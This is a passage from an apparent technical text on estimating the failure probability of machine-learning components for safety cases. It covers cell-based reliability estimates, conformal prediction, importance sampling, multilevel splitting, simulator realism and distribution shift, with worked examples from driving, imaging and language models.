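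1. **Cut the square into cells.** The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart. Cells with sides of 0.004 are too small to contain both, and 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them fill the square.
2. **Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell.** Kernel density estimation places a smooth hill over every collected point and averages the hills, so the result is highest where points are dense. The height at a cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area gives its probability.
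3. **Estimate the share of inputs that the model gets wrong in each cell.** The analyst runs the model on random points from the cell and compares its answers with the true label, which comes from a collected point in the same cell. If the cell is empty, the analyst uses the model's own most common answer there as the true label. If it contains points from both classes, the analyst assumes that the model is always wrong.
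4. **Multiply and add.** This is the same weighted sum as for driving conditions, with cells in place of conditions.

With four cells, the calculation might look like this:

| Cell | Probability of use | Share wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the boundary between classes | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Somewhat closer | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Next to the boundary | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Contains both classes | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
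| **Failure probability** | | | **0.0125** |

The cell that contains both classes contributes 80% of the total, even though inputs rarely fall in it. Assuming the worst for that cell is cautious, but the method is useful only if such cells are very rare.

To get an upper bound with 97.5% confidence, the analyst combines the uncertainty from all the cells and adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate.

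### Lower for points, higher for images

Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

| Data | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.4% |

The estimate is lower than the test error for the points and higher for both image collections. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to robustness. In the square, the model is right almost everywhere except near the boundary between the classes, so most cells add nothing to the estimate. Image models trained in the ordinary way are much less robust. Around one CIFAR-10 test image, the model misclassified 42% of the versions in which each colour value had changed by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

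This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The method assumes that the collected data come from the operational profile. If the test set does too, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. A large gap between the test error and the cell method's estimate then means either that the test set is small or that the cell method is biased. On another set of artificial points, with sparse training data, the test error was 8.0% and the estimate only 0.83%. On a denser set, they were much closer, at 0.79% and 0.52%.

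The labels probably account for part of the gap. In the Siemens example, the collected points are the training set, on which the model is wrong only 0.05% of the time, and the model labels the empty cells, which are more numerous when data are sparse. Both make the model look better than it is. For images, the method can make the model look worse than it is, because it tests noisy versions that the camera may never produce. The 23.4% for CIFAR-10 is best read as an error rate on noisy copies of the photographs.

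The upper bound for the Siemens example also needs checking. The published estimate is 0.4891% and the bound is 0.4899%. The listed variance is 0.000004, so the standard deviation would be 0.002, and adding 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate would give a bound of about 0.88%. The published bound matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance. Either the column contains standard deviations under the wrong heading, or the bound is too low by nearly half.

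The 2021 image estimates have no upper bound because the variance formula requires a result from every cell. Even a 784-pixel MNIST image has far too many possible versions to test them all.

### Six assumptions

The method depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Different classes are some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | Choosing the cell size |
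| The collected data represent the operational profile | Estimating each cell's probability |
| All inputs in a small enough cell have the same true label | Judging the random points |
| In every cell, the model does better than random guessing | Labelling empty cells |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Drawing the random points |
| The estimates for all cells are independent | Calculating the upper bound |

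The minimum distance has some empirical support. Yang and colleagues, whom Dong and colleagues cite, found that images from different classes were well separated in several real collections. Half the distance between the closest pair was usually three to seven times the size of the changes used in robustness studies. However, these distances are only between collected images, and adding more images can reduce the smallest distance but not increase it. An image that could belong to either class, such as the dark shape in fog that may be a person or a post, reduces the distance to zero, and then no cell is small enough to guarantee a single class.

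For a safety analysis, the weakest assumption is that the vote gives the correct label in empty cells. Suppose the pedestrian model misses everyone who carries a large mirror, and the team has no such images. The model predicts "no pedestrian" throughout those cells, the vote treats this as the true label, and the estimated error is zero. With two classes, the estimated error for an empty cell cannot exceed 50%, however bad the model is. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong where a model fails throughout a region, and suggest detecting such regions by other means or paying people to label them.

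Assuming that cells are independent makes the upper bound too optimistic. In the Siemens example, the hills in the density estimate have a width setting of 0.2, which is 50 times the side of a cell. Neighbouring cells therefore get their probabilities from almost the same points, so if one cell's probability is too low, its neighbour's is likely to be too low as well. Suppose all 62,500 cells contribute equally to the failure probability and each cell's probability has a standard error of 10%. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the total has a standard error of 10% / √62,500 = 0.04% of its value. If the cells in each block of 50 by 50 share the same error, there are only 25 independent blocks, and the standard error is 10% / √25 = 2%. Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify, but defend it as a common simplification that keeps the mathematics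 manageable.

Assuming that inputs are spread evenly within each cell may be harmless in the square, where a cell is a tiny patch, but the assumption matters much more for images.

### Extending the method to larger images

Dong and colleagues compress each image because the original image space has too many cells to handle. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. For MNIST, eight numbers replace the 784 pixels. They estimate the density of the collected images in this compressed form, where a few tens of thousands of examples are less sparse. They then turn each example back into an image and test the classifier on random variations within a fixed distance of each reconstruction.

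Wrong answers can be extremely rare among these variations, so they use multilevel splitting, a sampling technique for rare events, instead of simple random sampling. Finally, they randomly sample the images and calculate an average error weighted by density, with an upper bound. This adds a seventh assumption, that the choice of sample is the main source of uncertainty and the errors in the density and robustness estimates are negligible.

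They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the developers deliberately alter the training images to provoke mistakes.

| Model | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

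For CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimate by more than two-thirds. A team would therefore choose the ordinary model if it relied on test error and the adversarially trained model if it relied on the estimate. The right choice depends on how much noise the camera adds in use.

The MNIST estimates are more doubtful. The estimate for the ordinary model fell from 3.65% in the 2021 paper to 0.047%, although the test error stayed the same. The new estimate is about one-fiftieth of that test error. Dong and colleagues attribute the low value to very uneven weights, since the unweighted average was higher than the test error.

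Weighting by density looks like a mistake if the collected images already represent the operational profile, because common kinds of image already appear more often in the random sample and the weighting counts their frequency again. Suppose 90 of 100 collected images are typical, with an error of 1%, and ten are unusual, with an error of 20%. The correct average is 2.9%. If each typical image also gets nine times the weight of an unusual one, the average falls to 1.2%. A team with representative data should use the unweighted average.

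The estimate also depends on how far the analyst lets the variations stray from the original. Dong and colleagues tested CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. It is a decision tree with 11 inputs, small enough to check the estimate against 100,000 simple random samples, and the two methods agreed. But the estimated failure probability rose as they allowed larger variations. The tool's actual failure rate in a hospital does not depend on the limit chosen for the analysis, so the analyst has to justify that limit with evidence about how much the inputs really vary.

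### A safety argument for an underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues connect such an estimate to the safety of a whole system using a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. The vehicle must recognise six kinds of object, including a gas tank and its docking cage, and keep a safe distance from the equipment.

Their argument starts from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and breaks that claim down into requirements. Analysts consider what could go wrong with each flow of data, such as the object detector sending a wrong value to the path planner. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard, here the loss of safe distance. Starting from a tolerable probability for the hazard, they work down the tree to find the highest failure probability the classifier may have. The cell method is meant to provide evidence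 that the classifier stays below this limit. Developers must justify each of the method's assumptions as a claim about their own application, which makes a weak assumption difficult to hide.

In their argument, Dong and colleagues define an "input" as the image in which an object first comes into view, so that they can treat inputs as independent. This definition also brings the figure closer to a failure probability per encounter, which is more useful in an FMEA than one per image. The vehicle must also locate the object, detect it in time and keep track of it, but Dong and colleagues leave the arguments for these functions to future work.

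The vehicle uses YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. For the assessment, the researchers compressed each 256-by-256-pixel image to eight numbers. The images reconstructed from these numbers keep the main object but blur the background, so the method tests the detector on cleaner scenes than the vehicle's camera would capture. The researchers also removed images with more than one kind of object. Both choices could hide mistakes the detector would make in cluttered water.

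The paper presents the vehicle's results only as curves and gives no numerical target to compare them with. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but acknowledge that there may be too little data. They show how a developer could structure the argument, but do not provide the limit for the classifier.

Dong and colleagues repeated the assessment on a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced the detector's mean average precision, a combined measure of how well it finds and labels objects, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images. For the underwater vehicle, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.85, and the estimated failure probability improved. They warn that a loss as large as the wheeled robot's can make a detector less reliable overall, even if it copes better with altered images.

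### Pixel noise and the changes met on the road

The most important objection to the approach is that small, random pixel changes differ from the changes a camera records in use, such as when a pedestrian takes a step, a cloud covers the sun, or rain falls on the lens. A step changes some pixels from the colour of a coat to the colour of the road, which is far outside the permitted variation.

Random sampling can also miss realistic changes that are within the permitted range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If the analyst changes each one independently by up to ±0.1, the increases and decreases almost cancel, and the average brightness has a standard deviation of only about 0.001. An image that is brighter by 0.01 throughout is allowed, but it is nearly ten standard deviations from the average, so the analyst will practically never test it. Dong and colleagues report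 an estimated error of 10⁻¹⁹ around one MNIST digit. That estimate therefore describes errors under random noise and gives no assurance that the model will correctly classify the same digit written with a slightly thicker pen.

Dong and colleagues reply that the even spread is only a default. They expect inputs within a very small region to differ mainly by noise, but analysts can use another distribution if they have evidence for it. Ideally, they say, the distribution would represent natural variations such as changes in lighting, and research on measuring how natural an altered image looks could help.

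This works well for the factory camera under fixed lights, because its owner can photograph the same part many times, measure how the pixel values vary and draw the test images from that distribution. The pedestrian team can measure its sensor noise in the same way, but has no comparable distribution for clothing, posture or weather. Changes in these move an image into a different cell, so the method accounts for them only if the team has already collected similar images.

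Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) divide the input space by detailed operating conditions rather than pixel distance, and allocate more tests to areas with greater risk. Engineers can understand and count these areas, but a ball in pixel space has no known equivalent on the road. The pedestrian team would do better to take the weights from operating conditions and test robustness within each condition. It could measure the miss rate at night, for instance, then repeat the test with realistic sensor noise and changes in exposure. If the miss rate rises from 4% to 9%, the original figure depends on a cleaner signal than the camera may provide.

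### Conformal prediction and bounds on reliability

A safety case needs a bound on the failure probability more than a best estimate. *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024) addresses this need, since a lower bound on reliability gives an upper bound on failure probability. Conformal prediction, a general technique, provides a statistical guarantee without cells or a density estimate.

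Developers first choose a score that measures how badly the model's output fits the right answer. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) gives the distance between a predicted and an actual value as an example. They calculate the score for a set of labelled calibration examples and use the results to set a limit C, such that

P(score of the next example ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the failure probability they are willing to accept. For a classifier, the limit produces a set of possible labels in place of a single answer, such as "pedestrian or post". The guarantee is that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

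The guarantee holds for any model, but does not give the failure probability of the model's single best answer. A poor model can satisfy the guarantee by producing large sets. If the car brakes whenever "pedestrian" is in the set, it will then brake for many posts.

The probability in the formula is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. Suppose they use 999 examples and set C to the highest score among them, which guarantees δ = 0.1%. For continuous scores, the chance that the limit they obtain has a failure probability above 0.1% is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%, and the chance that it is above 0.2% is about 14%. Every car in the fleet would use the same limit, so a high failure probability would affect all of them and would not average out across the fleet.

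Training-conditional conformal prediction is a variant meant to support a claim about the particular calibration set. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) argues that its use in safety certification does not provide valid guarantees, and recommends traditional binomial confidence intervals. A binomial interval is the better choice for an occurrence figure because the team wants to know how often one frozen model is wrong, and such an interval estimates that rate directly from the number of errors in a random sample.

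Conformal prediction also needs representative data. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution but requires exchangeable data. Data are exchangeable if reordering the calibration examples and the new one would not change their joint probability. Calibration images from the dry region would not support a guarantee for the wet one.

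*Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* (2023) examines whether conformal prediction can give guarantees strong enough for safety-critical uses. One obstacle is the number of calibration examples needed. With k examples, the smallest δ that developers can guarantee with a finite limit is 1/(k + 1), so a δ of one in 10 million would require 9,999,999 correctly labeled examples.

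## Estimating rare failures by simulation and importance sampling

Labeling ten million pedestrian encounters by hand is impractical. A driving simulator needs no annotators, because the correct label is set when the program places a pedestrian in the road. Engineers can simulate dangerous encounters without risk to anyone and count how often the car hits the pedestrian, which gives a failure probability per encounter for the whole function. But safety targets require failure rates so low that even simulation is too slow to measure them unless engineers choose their runs carefully.

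### One hundred million runs

Suppose the car hits the pedestrian in one encounter in a million. The engineers draw N encounters at random from the operational profile and divide the number of collisions by N, a method called plain Monte Carlo sampling. If the true probability is p, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (N · p)) ≈ 1 / √(N · p).

The product N · p is the expected number of collisions, so the precision depends on how many collisions the engineers see. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 collisions, and therefore

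N = 1 / (10⁻⁶ × 0.1²) = 100 million runs.

At ten seconds a run, one computer would need about 32 years. A thousand computers would finish in 12 days, but the team would have to start again each time it retrained the model.

### Weighting the dangerous runs

In importance sampling, engineers draw the encounters from a different distribution, q, in which dangerous ones are common, and then correct for having done so. Let e(x) be the probability that encounter x ends in a collision. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure probability by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

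P(failure) = Σ p(x) · e(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · e(x).

The last expression is an average over encounters drawn from q, with each collision given a weight of p(x) / q(x) instead of 1. The engineers add the weights of all the runs that ended in a collision and divide by N. The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every encounter in which the car might fail.

In this example, the engineers make 10,000 runs and devote 80% of them to two rare situations:

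| Encounter | Real share | Share of runs | Weight | Collision probability | Expected collisions | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crossing | 98.99% | 20% | 4.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult steps out at night | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.1 |
| Child runs out from behind a van at night | 0.01% | 40% | 0.00025 | 10% | 400 | 0.1 |

Without weights, 404 collisions in 10,000 runs would give an estimated failure probability of 4%. With the weights, the estimate is 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.00002, which equals the true value of 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.1. Its relative standard error is about 25%, and plain sampling would need about 800,000 runs to match that. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the four collisions with adults, because each counts 100 times as much as a collision with a child.

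### Choosing the sampling distribution

The ideal q would contain only failures, in their real proportions. Every run would then end in a collision with the same weight, p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Engineers can't build this distribution without already knowing p, but they can approach it in stages. The cross-entropy method, which Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s, works like this:

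1. Run a batch of encounters from the realistic distribution and score each by how close it came to a collision.
2. Keep the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 1%.
3. Adjust the sampling distribution to resemble those runs, using the weights to account for how the batch was drawn.
4. Draw a new batch from the adjusted distribution and repeat until the worst runs are real failures.
5. Fix the distribution, draw a fresh sample and calculate the weighted estimate.

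The name comes from cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, which step 3 minimises.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to driving software on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway. Five other vehicles imitated human drivers recorded there. A failure was a near-collision, in which the time left before impact at current speeds fell below a threshold. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many of these events as plain sampling.

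The gain in precision was smaller. For software that drove by lidar, with 100,000 runs each, the standard errors at the rarest threshold were 8.9 per million with the cross-entropy method and 14.1 per million without it. But the search for the sampling distribution had already taken 500,000 runs, and using those for plain sampling would have given a better estimate. The method did better on software that drove by camera, where a search of 20,000 runs cut the standard error at the rarest threshold by more than half. These events had probabilities of around one in 100,000 or more, and the method helps more when failures are rarer.

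### Six levels, each reached one time in ten

Multilevel splitting reaches one in a million by a different route. The engineers run 10,000 encounters and note how close the car came to the pedestrian in each. They set the first level at the distance that the closest 1,000 runs achieved. They copy those runs until they have 10,000 again, then make many small random changes to each copy. They accept a change only if it keeps the run beyond the level, and at a rate that preserves the realistic proportions of encounters. The closest tenth of the new runs sets the second level. If the sixth level is a collision, its probability is

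0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

At each level, the engineers only have to estimate a probability of about one in ten. If the six estimates were independent, their relative variances would add to 6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × N) = 54 / N. A relative standard error of 10% would then take N = 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all, plus the computation needed to change the copies. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) credits Cérou and Guyader, and Au and Beck, with the version that sets its own levels. Au and Beck called it subset simulation.

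Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting to neural networks because importance sampling works poorly on inputs with many dimensions, such as images. One test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, along with 500 properties that its outputs should satisfy. Other researchers had proved that 172 of these could be violated. Splitting found a violation of every one, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took three minutes and 10 billion draws for each property, and missed eight.

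Most of the computation went into changing the copies. With 10,000 copies and 1,000 changes to each, every level took 10 million evaluations of the network. For a failure probability of one in a million, this takes modestly fewer evaluations than plain sampling, but for one in a trillion it takes little more than 100 million instead of 100 trillion. The inputs were drawn uniformly from a permitted range, so the results measure how much of that range violates a property, not how often the network fails in use.

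### Learning where the failures are

Both methods need a score that shows how close a run came to failing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) knew only whether each run failed. They tested a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely for a program to learn which starting positions were dangerous. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen far more often during training, so the researchers trained a failure predictor on records of those runs and used it to choose starting positions for the finished agent.

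The predictor found a first failure with 198 times fewer attempts for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. It helped less with estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three. The attempts needed for that fell from 11,000 to 750 for the car (14 times fewer) and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid (34 times fewer). An estimate needs every important kind of failure in the right proportion, rather than a single failure of any kind. The approach also assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to those of its predecessors. A pedestrian team could use earlier versions of its model in this way, but retraining may have introduced new weaknesses.

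Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved the largest reduction in the number of runs needed, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*). They trained the surrounding traffic to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, at selected moments. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and contain no information about crashes, so the researchers removed them from the training data. In the basic test, on a two-lane motorway, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs with the trained traffic and in about one in six million with natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from the trained traffic agreed with the natural rate. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs on average with the trained traffic, compared with 190 million with natural traffic.

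They then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, where 156 tests on one and 117 on the other were enough to estimate the crash rate. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track. The study varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles but left out weather, so an engineer cannot use these crash rates to estimate failures in low sun or rain.

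### Replacing the camera with a model of its errors

A simulator could include the detector's mistakes by rendering an image for every moment and passing it to the detector, but rendering is slow, and a detector may make different mistakes on artificial images than on real ones. A perception error model avoids both problems by taking the true positions of objects from the simulator and returning what the detector would probably have reported. *CoPEM* (2022) writes the detector's output as the true world plus an error. One part of the model decides whether the detector reports an object at all, and another draws an error in properties such as its position. Both can depend on the conditions. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built such models from the nuScenes driving data and used them to compare cars with cameras, lidar or both.

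*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) combines an error model with importance sampling. The researchers ran a vehicle detector on real street photographs and trained a small network to predict whether the detector would find a vehicle, using 14 values such as distance and how much of the vehicle was hidden. They then put this network in a simulated car that followed another at 70 km/h. When the car in front stopped, the following car had to detect it and brake. None of 10,000 runs with ordinary sampling ended in a crash. With adapted sampling, 52 of 100 runs did, and the estimated probability of a crash was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

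That figure is far below any safety target, but it isn't reliable enough to enter in a worksheet. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of many consecutive misses, which assumes that the misses are independent given the 14 values. Innes and Ramamoorthy also acknowledge that their model can't produce false detections of vehicles and that it omits weather and time of day.

An error model can't capture how errors depend on variables it leaves out. If a pedestrian detector misses everyone in a wheelchair and the error model has no variable for wheelchairs, the error model averages those misses over all pedestrians. The simulated car then misses each wheelchair user only occasionally and for an instant, whereas the real car would never detect them.

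Detection rates measured on limited data are also uncertain. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) accounts for this by giving the detection rate at each distance as a range, which produces a range for the probability of staying safe. In a simulated emergency-braking test, that range contained the true probability at every setting tried, while a version using single detection rates never produced the true probability. The detector saw only simulated images of one model of car, so the experiment supports the statistical method but doesn't test whether it works on real images.

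### Perception errors in a commercial truck

Most of these methods had been tried only on simple research software until *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple research planner crashed in 40% of plain simulation runs, while the commercial planner completed 2,000 such runs without a collision.

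Two search methods did make the truck crash. Adaptive stress testing, which rewards a learning program for finding likely noise that leads to a collision, succeeded in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method repeatedly retrains a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, on the noise that brought the truck closest to a crash. It succeeded in only 3.1% of 300 runs, but the noise that caused its collisions was much less improbable, and the collisions were more varied than those from stress testing, which tended to settle on one pattern. These percentages measure how well each method finds crashes. They are not occurrence figures, because the search chose the noise.

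A high success rate can be misleading about a sampler's quality, because a sampler that only repeated one crash would have a perfect rate. In addition to success rate, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measures coverage, which is how much of the variety of real failures the sampler reproduces. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) looks for failures in images, generating realistic pictures that make a detector miss objects or report ones that aren't there. Engineers can learn from these pictures but can't use them to tell how often a camera would capture anything similar.

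### Failures the sampler never reaches

Poor coverage is dangerous because it can make an estimate too low yet apparently precise. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* for a case with two separate failure regions. Suppose scene brightness follows a standard bell curve, and the car hits the pedestrian if the brightness is at least four standard deviations above average (glare) or three below (darkness). The engineers know about the glare and centre their sampling on it.

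| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Collision in glare | 0.00003 |
| Collision in darkness | 0.00135 |
| True total | 0.00138 |
| Typical estimate from 10,000 runs centred on glare | 0.00003, with a standard error of about 2% |

The true probability is 44 times the estimate. More runs would hardly help, because this sampler produces a dark enough scene about once in a trillion runs. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, but that average includes the enormous weights of dark scenes that the engineers will never see. Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting can both miss a region in this way.

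In the car-following experiment, Innes and Ramamoorthy also tried a simple sampler that caused 77 crashes in 100 runs, more than their adapted sampler did. It estimated the failure probability at 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸, with a standard error of only 18%, but the adapted sampler's estimate was about 33 orders of magnitude higher. When the simple sampler was given 1,000 runs, its estimate rose by a factor of 18,000, so the first standard error was not a reliable measure of the estimate's accuracy.

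When two valid samplers disagree this much, the higher estimate is more credible. An importance-sampling estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so the chance that it is at least 100 times the true value is at most 1%, but there is no similar limit on the chance that it is far too low.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of runs. A related safeguard draws a fixed share of the runs from the realistic distribution. If the engineers in the brightness example reserve 10% of their 10,000 runs for this, they have a 74% chance of seeing at least one collision in darkness. One such collision would get a weight of about ten and raise the estimate to roughly 0.001. For a hidden region with a probability of one in a million, the same 1,000 realistic runs would have only a 0.1%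 chance of a hit. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses this kind of mixed sampling for a robot that fails about once in 2,800 attempts.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error bound that holds for a finite number of runs. Such bounds generally need a limit on the weights, which can be set by drawing a share of the runs from the original distribution. With a 10% share the limit is ten, but in the worst case 10,000 runs are only as informative as 1,000 runs of plain simulation. A guarantee that covers unknown failure regions therefore gives up most of the reduction in runs that importance sampling offers.

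Arief and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of that region. Their guarantee holds only if making a failing scenario more extreme in every variable never makes it safe. The brightness example violates this condition, because a dark scene becomes safe as the light increases. Engineers could use separate variables for darkness and glare, but only if they already suspected that both were dangerous.

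### Wrong frequencies and wrong simulators

Like a weighted test error, the estimate holds only for the assumed mix of scenarios. If the engineers learn that children run out from behind vans three times as often as they thought, they can correct the estimate by recalculating the weights, without new runs. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, but add that a search based on a poor model can still find dangerous scenarios.

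Warner and colleagues set the noise in their simulation as an upper limit that a sensor must meet, rather than measuring it on the truck. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the limit should be at least as safe as in the simulation. That is reasonable for random position errors, but a limit on position noise does not cover a detector that misses a vehicle altogether.

An unrealistic simulator is harder to correct, because it gives the wrong outcome for a run regardless of how the engineers chose that run. This concern has grown with world models, which learn from video to generate what a camera will see next. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested three of them on 100 recorded accidents, starting half a second before impact. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, showed the collision in 9% and 12% of cases. In the rest, the other car often kept its distance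 or vanished, or the car carrying the camera slowed down against instructions. Both models had learned from driving data with almost no crashes. The third, a new model that also trained on accident videos, showed the collision in 86% of cases.

This is a large improvement, but the new model is still unsuitable for estimating a rare crash rate. It also showed a collision in 8% of 50 harmless clips from the same collection of dashcam videos. If one clip in 1,000 really led to a crash, the model would show crashes in

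0.001 × 0.86 + 0.999 × 0.08 ≈ 8.1%

of clips, about 80 times too many. On ordinary driving recordings, its false collision rate was no more than 1%, which could still make the estimate roughly ten times too high.

A simulator can also be unreliable even when its images look realistic. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compared two driving world models, and the one with better images was worse at following the car's commanded actions. They propose five levels of evidence for such simulators, from visual quality at the lowest to a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes at the highest. A simulated result would count as evidence of real-world safety only at the highest level.

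*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses real trials to correct the simulator's bias. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated tasks. Engineers repeat 200 of those tasks with the real robot, which fails eight times, compared with four in the matching simulations. They add the difference of two percentage points to the simulated rate and report 4%, with a confidence interval that reflects the small number of real trials. The method suits failures common enough to occur in those trials. If the simulated rate is one in a million, 200 real trials would very likely contain no failure even if the true rate were 100 times higher, so they could not expose the simulator's error.

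### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have applied the same estimators to language models, with text as the random input and an unwanted output as the rare event. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two importance-sampling methods with two that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. On three small language models, importance sampling was generally more accurate. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no text that triggers them and returns an estimate of zero. It proposes a form of multilevel splitting instead. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted output, then extrapolated from the highest of these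 probabilities to the much larger number of queries in use. They could predict how often especially risky queries would occur even when the test set contained none, though the forecasts depended heavily on the assumed shape of the tail.

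## Whether a measured error rate survives a change in conditions

Using a tested or simulated error rate as an occurrence figure assumes that the tested distribution will persist after release. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that essentially all evaluation in machine learning depends on this assumption. Critics reply that it never holds because streets, scanners and patients keep changing, and they can cite Daniels and Tudor's leap-day program. Conditions do always change, but some changes barely affect an estimate, while others make it worthless.

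### Three kinds of change

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries, which play the same role as the driving conditions in the weighted sum. Each domain's share of the data can change, or a new domain can appear. The correct answer for a given input can also change, which is called concept drift. Koh and colleagues note that this is common in medicine, where clinical procedures and label definitions change.

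| Change | Example | What the team lacks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of tested conditions | The pedestrian camera goes on sale in a wetter region | The new shares | Apply new weights |
| Untested kind of input | Snow falls, and the team has never tested in snow | The miss rate in snow | Record and label encounters in snow |
| Changed correct answer | A guideline lowers the size at which a lesion needs follow-up | Labels that follow the new guideline | Relabel the test set |

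Weighting test error by conditions of use repairs only the change in the mix. Suppose the carmaker takes the camera from the dry region, where the system misses 2.0% of pedestrians, to a mountain region where 10% of encounters happen in snow and the rest match the dry region. The overall miss rate is then

0.9 × 2.0% + 0.1 × m,

where m is the miss rate in snow. Since m could be anything from 0 to 100%, the total could be anything from 1.8% to 11.8%. The team can measure the share of snow as precisely as it likes without narrowing this range. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, state the conditions for this kind of reweighting: every input that occurs in use could also have occurred in the original data, and its correct answer has not changed.

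A change in the correct answers can raise the error rate even if the images and their mix stay the same. Suppose a program classifies 98% of scans correctly, and a new guideline reverses the correct answer for 5% of them. If the program's old mistakes were spread evenly across affected and unaffected scans, its error rate becomes 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.8%. The hospital can measure the new rate cheaply by relabelling its old test scans, but only if somebody notices that the guideline affects their labels.

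### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues tested how much an error rate changes when people try to keep the conditions the same. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid annotators the original instructions, and selected 10,000 images.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

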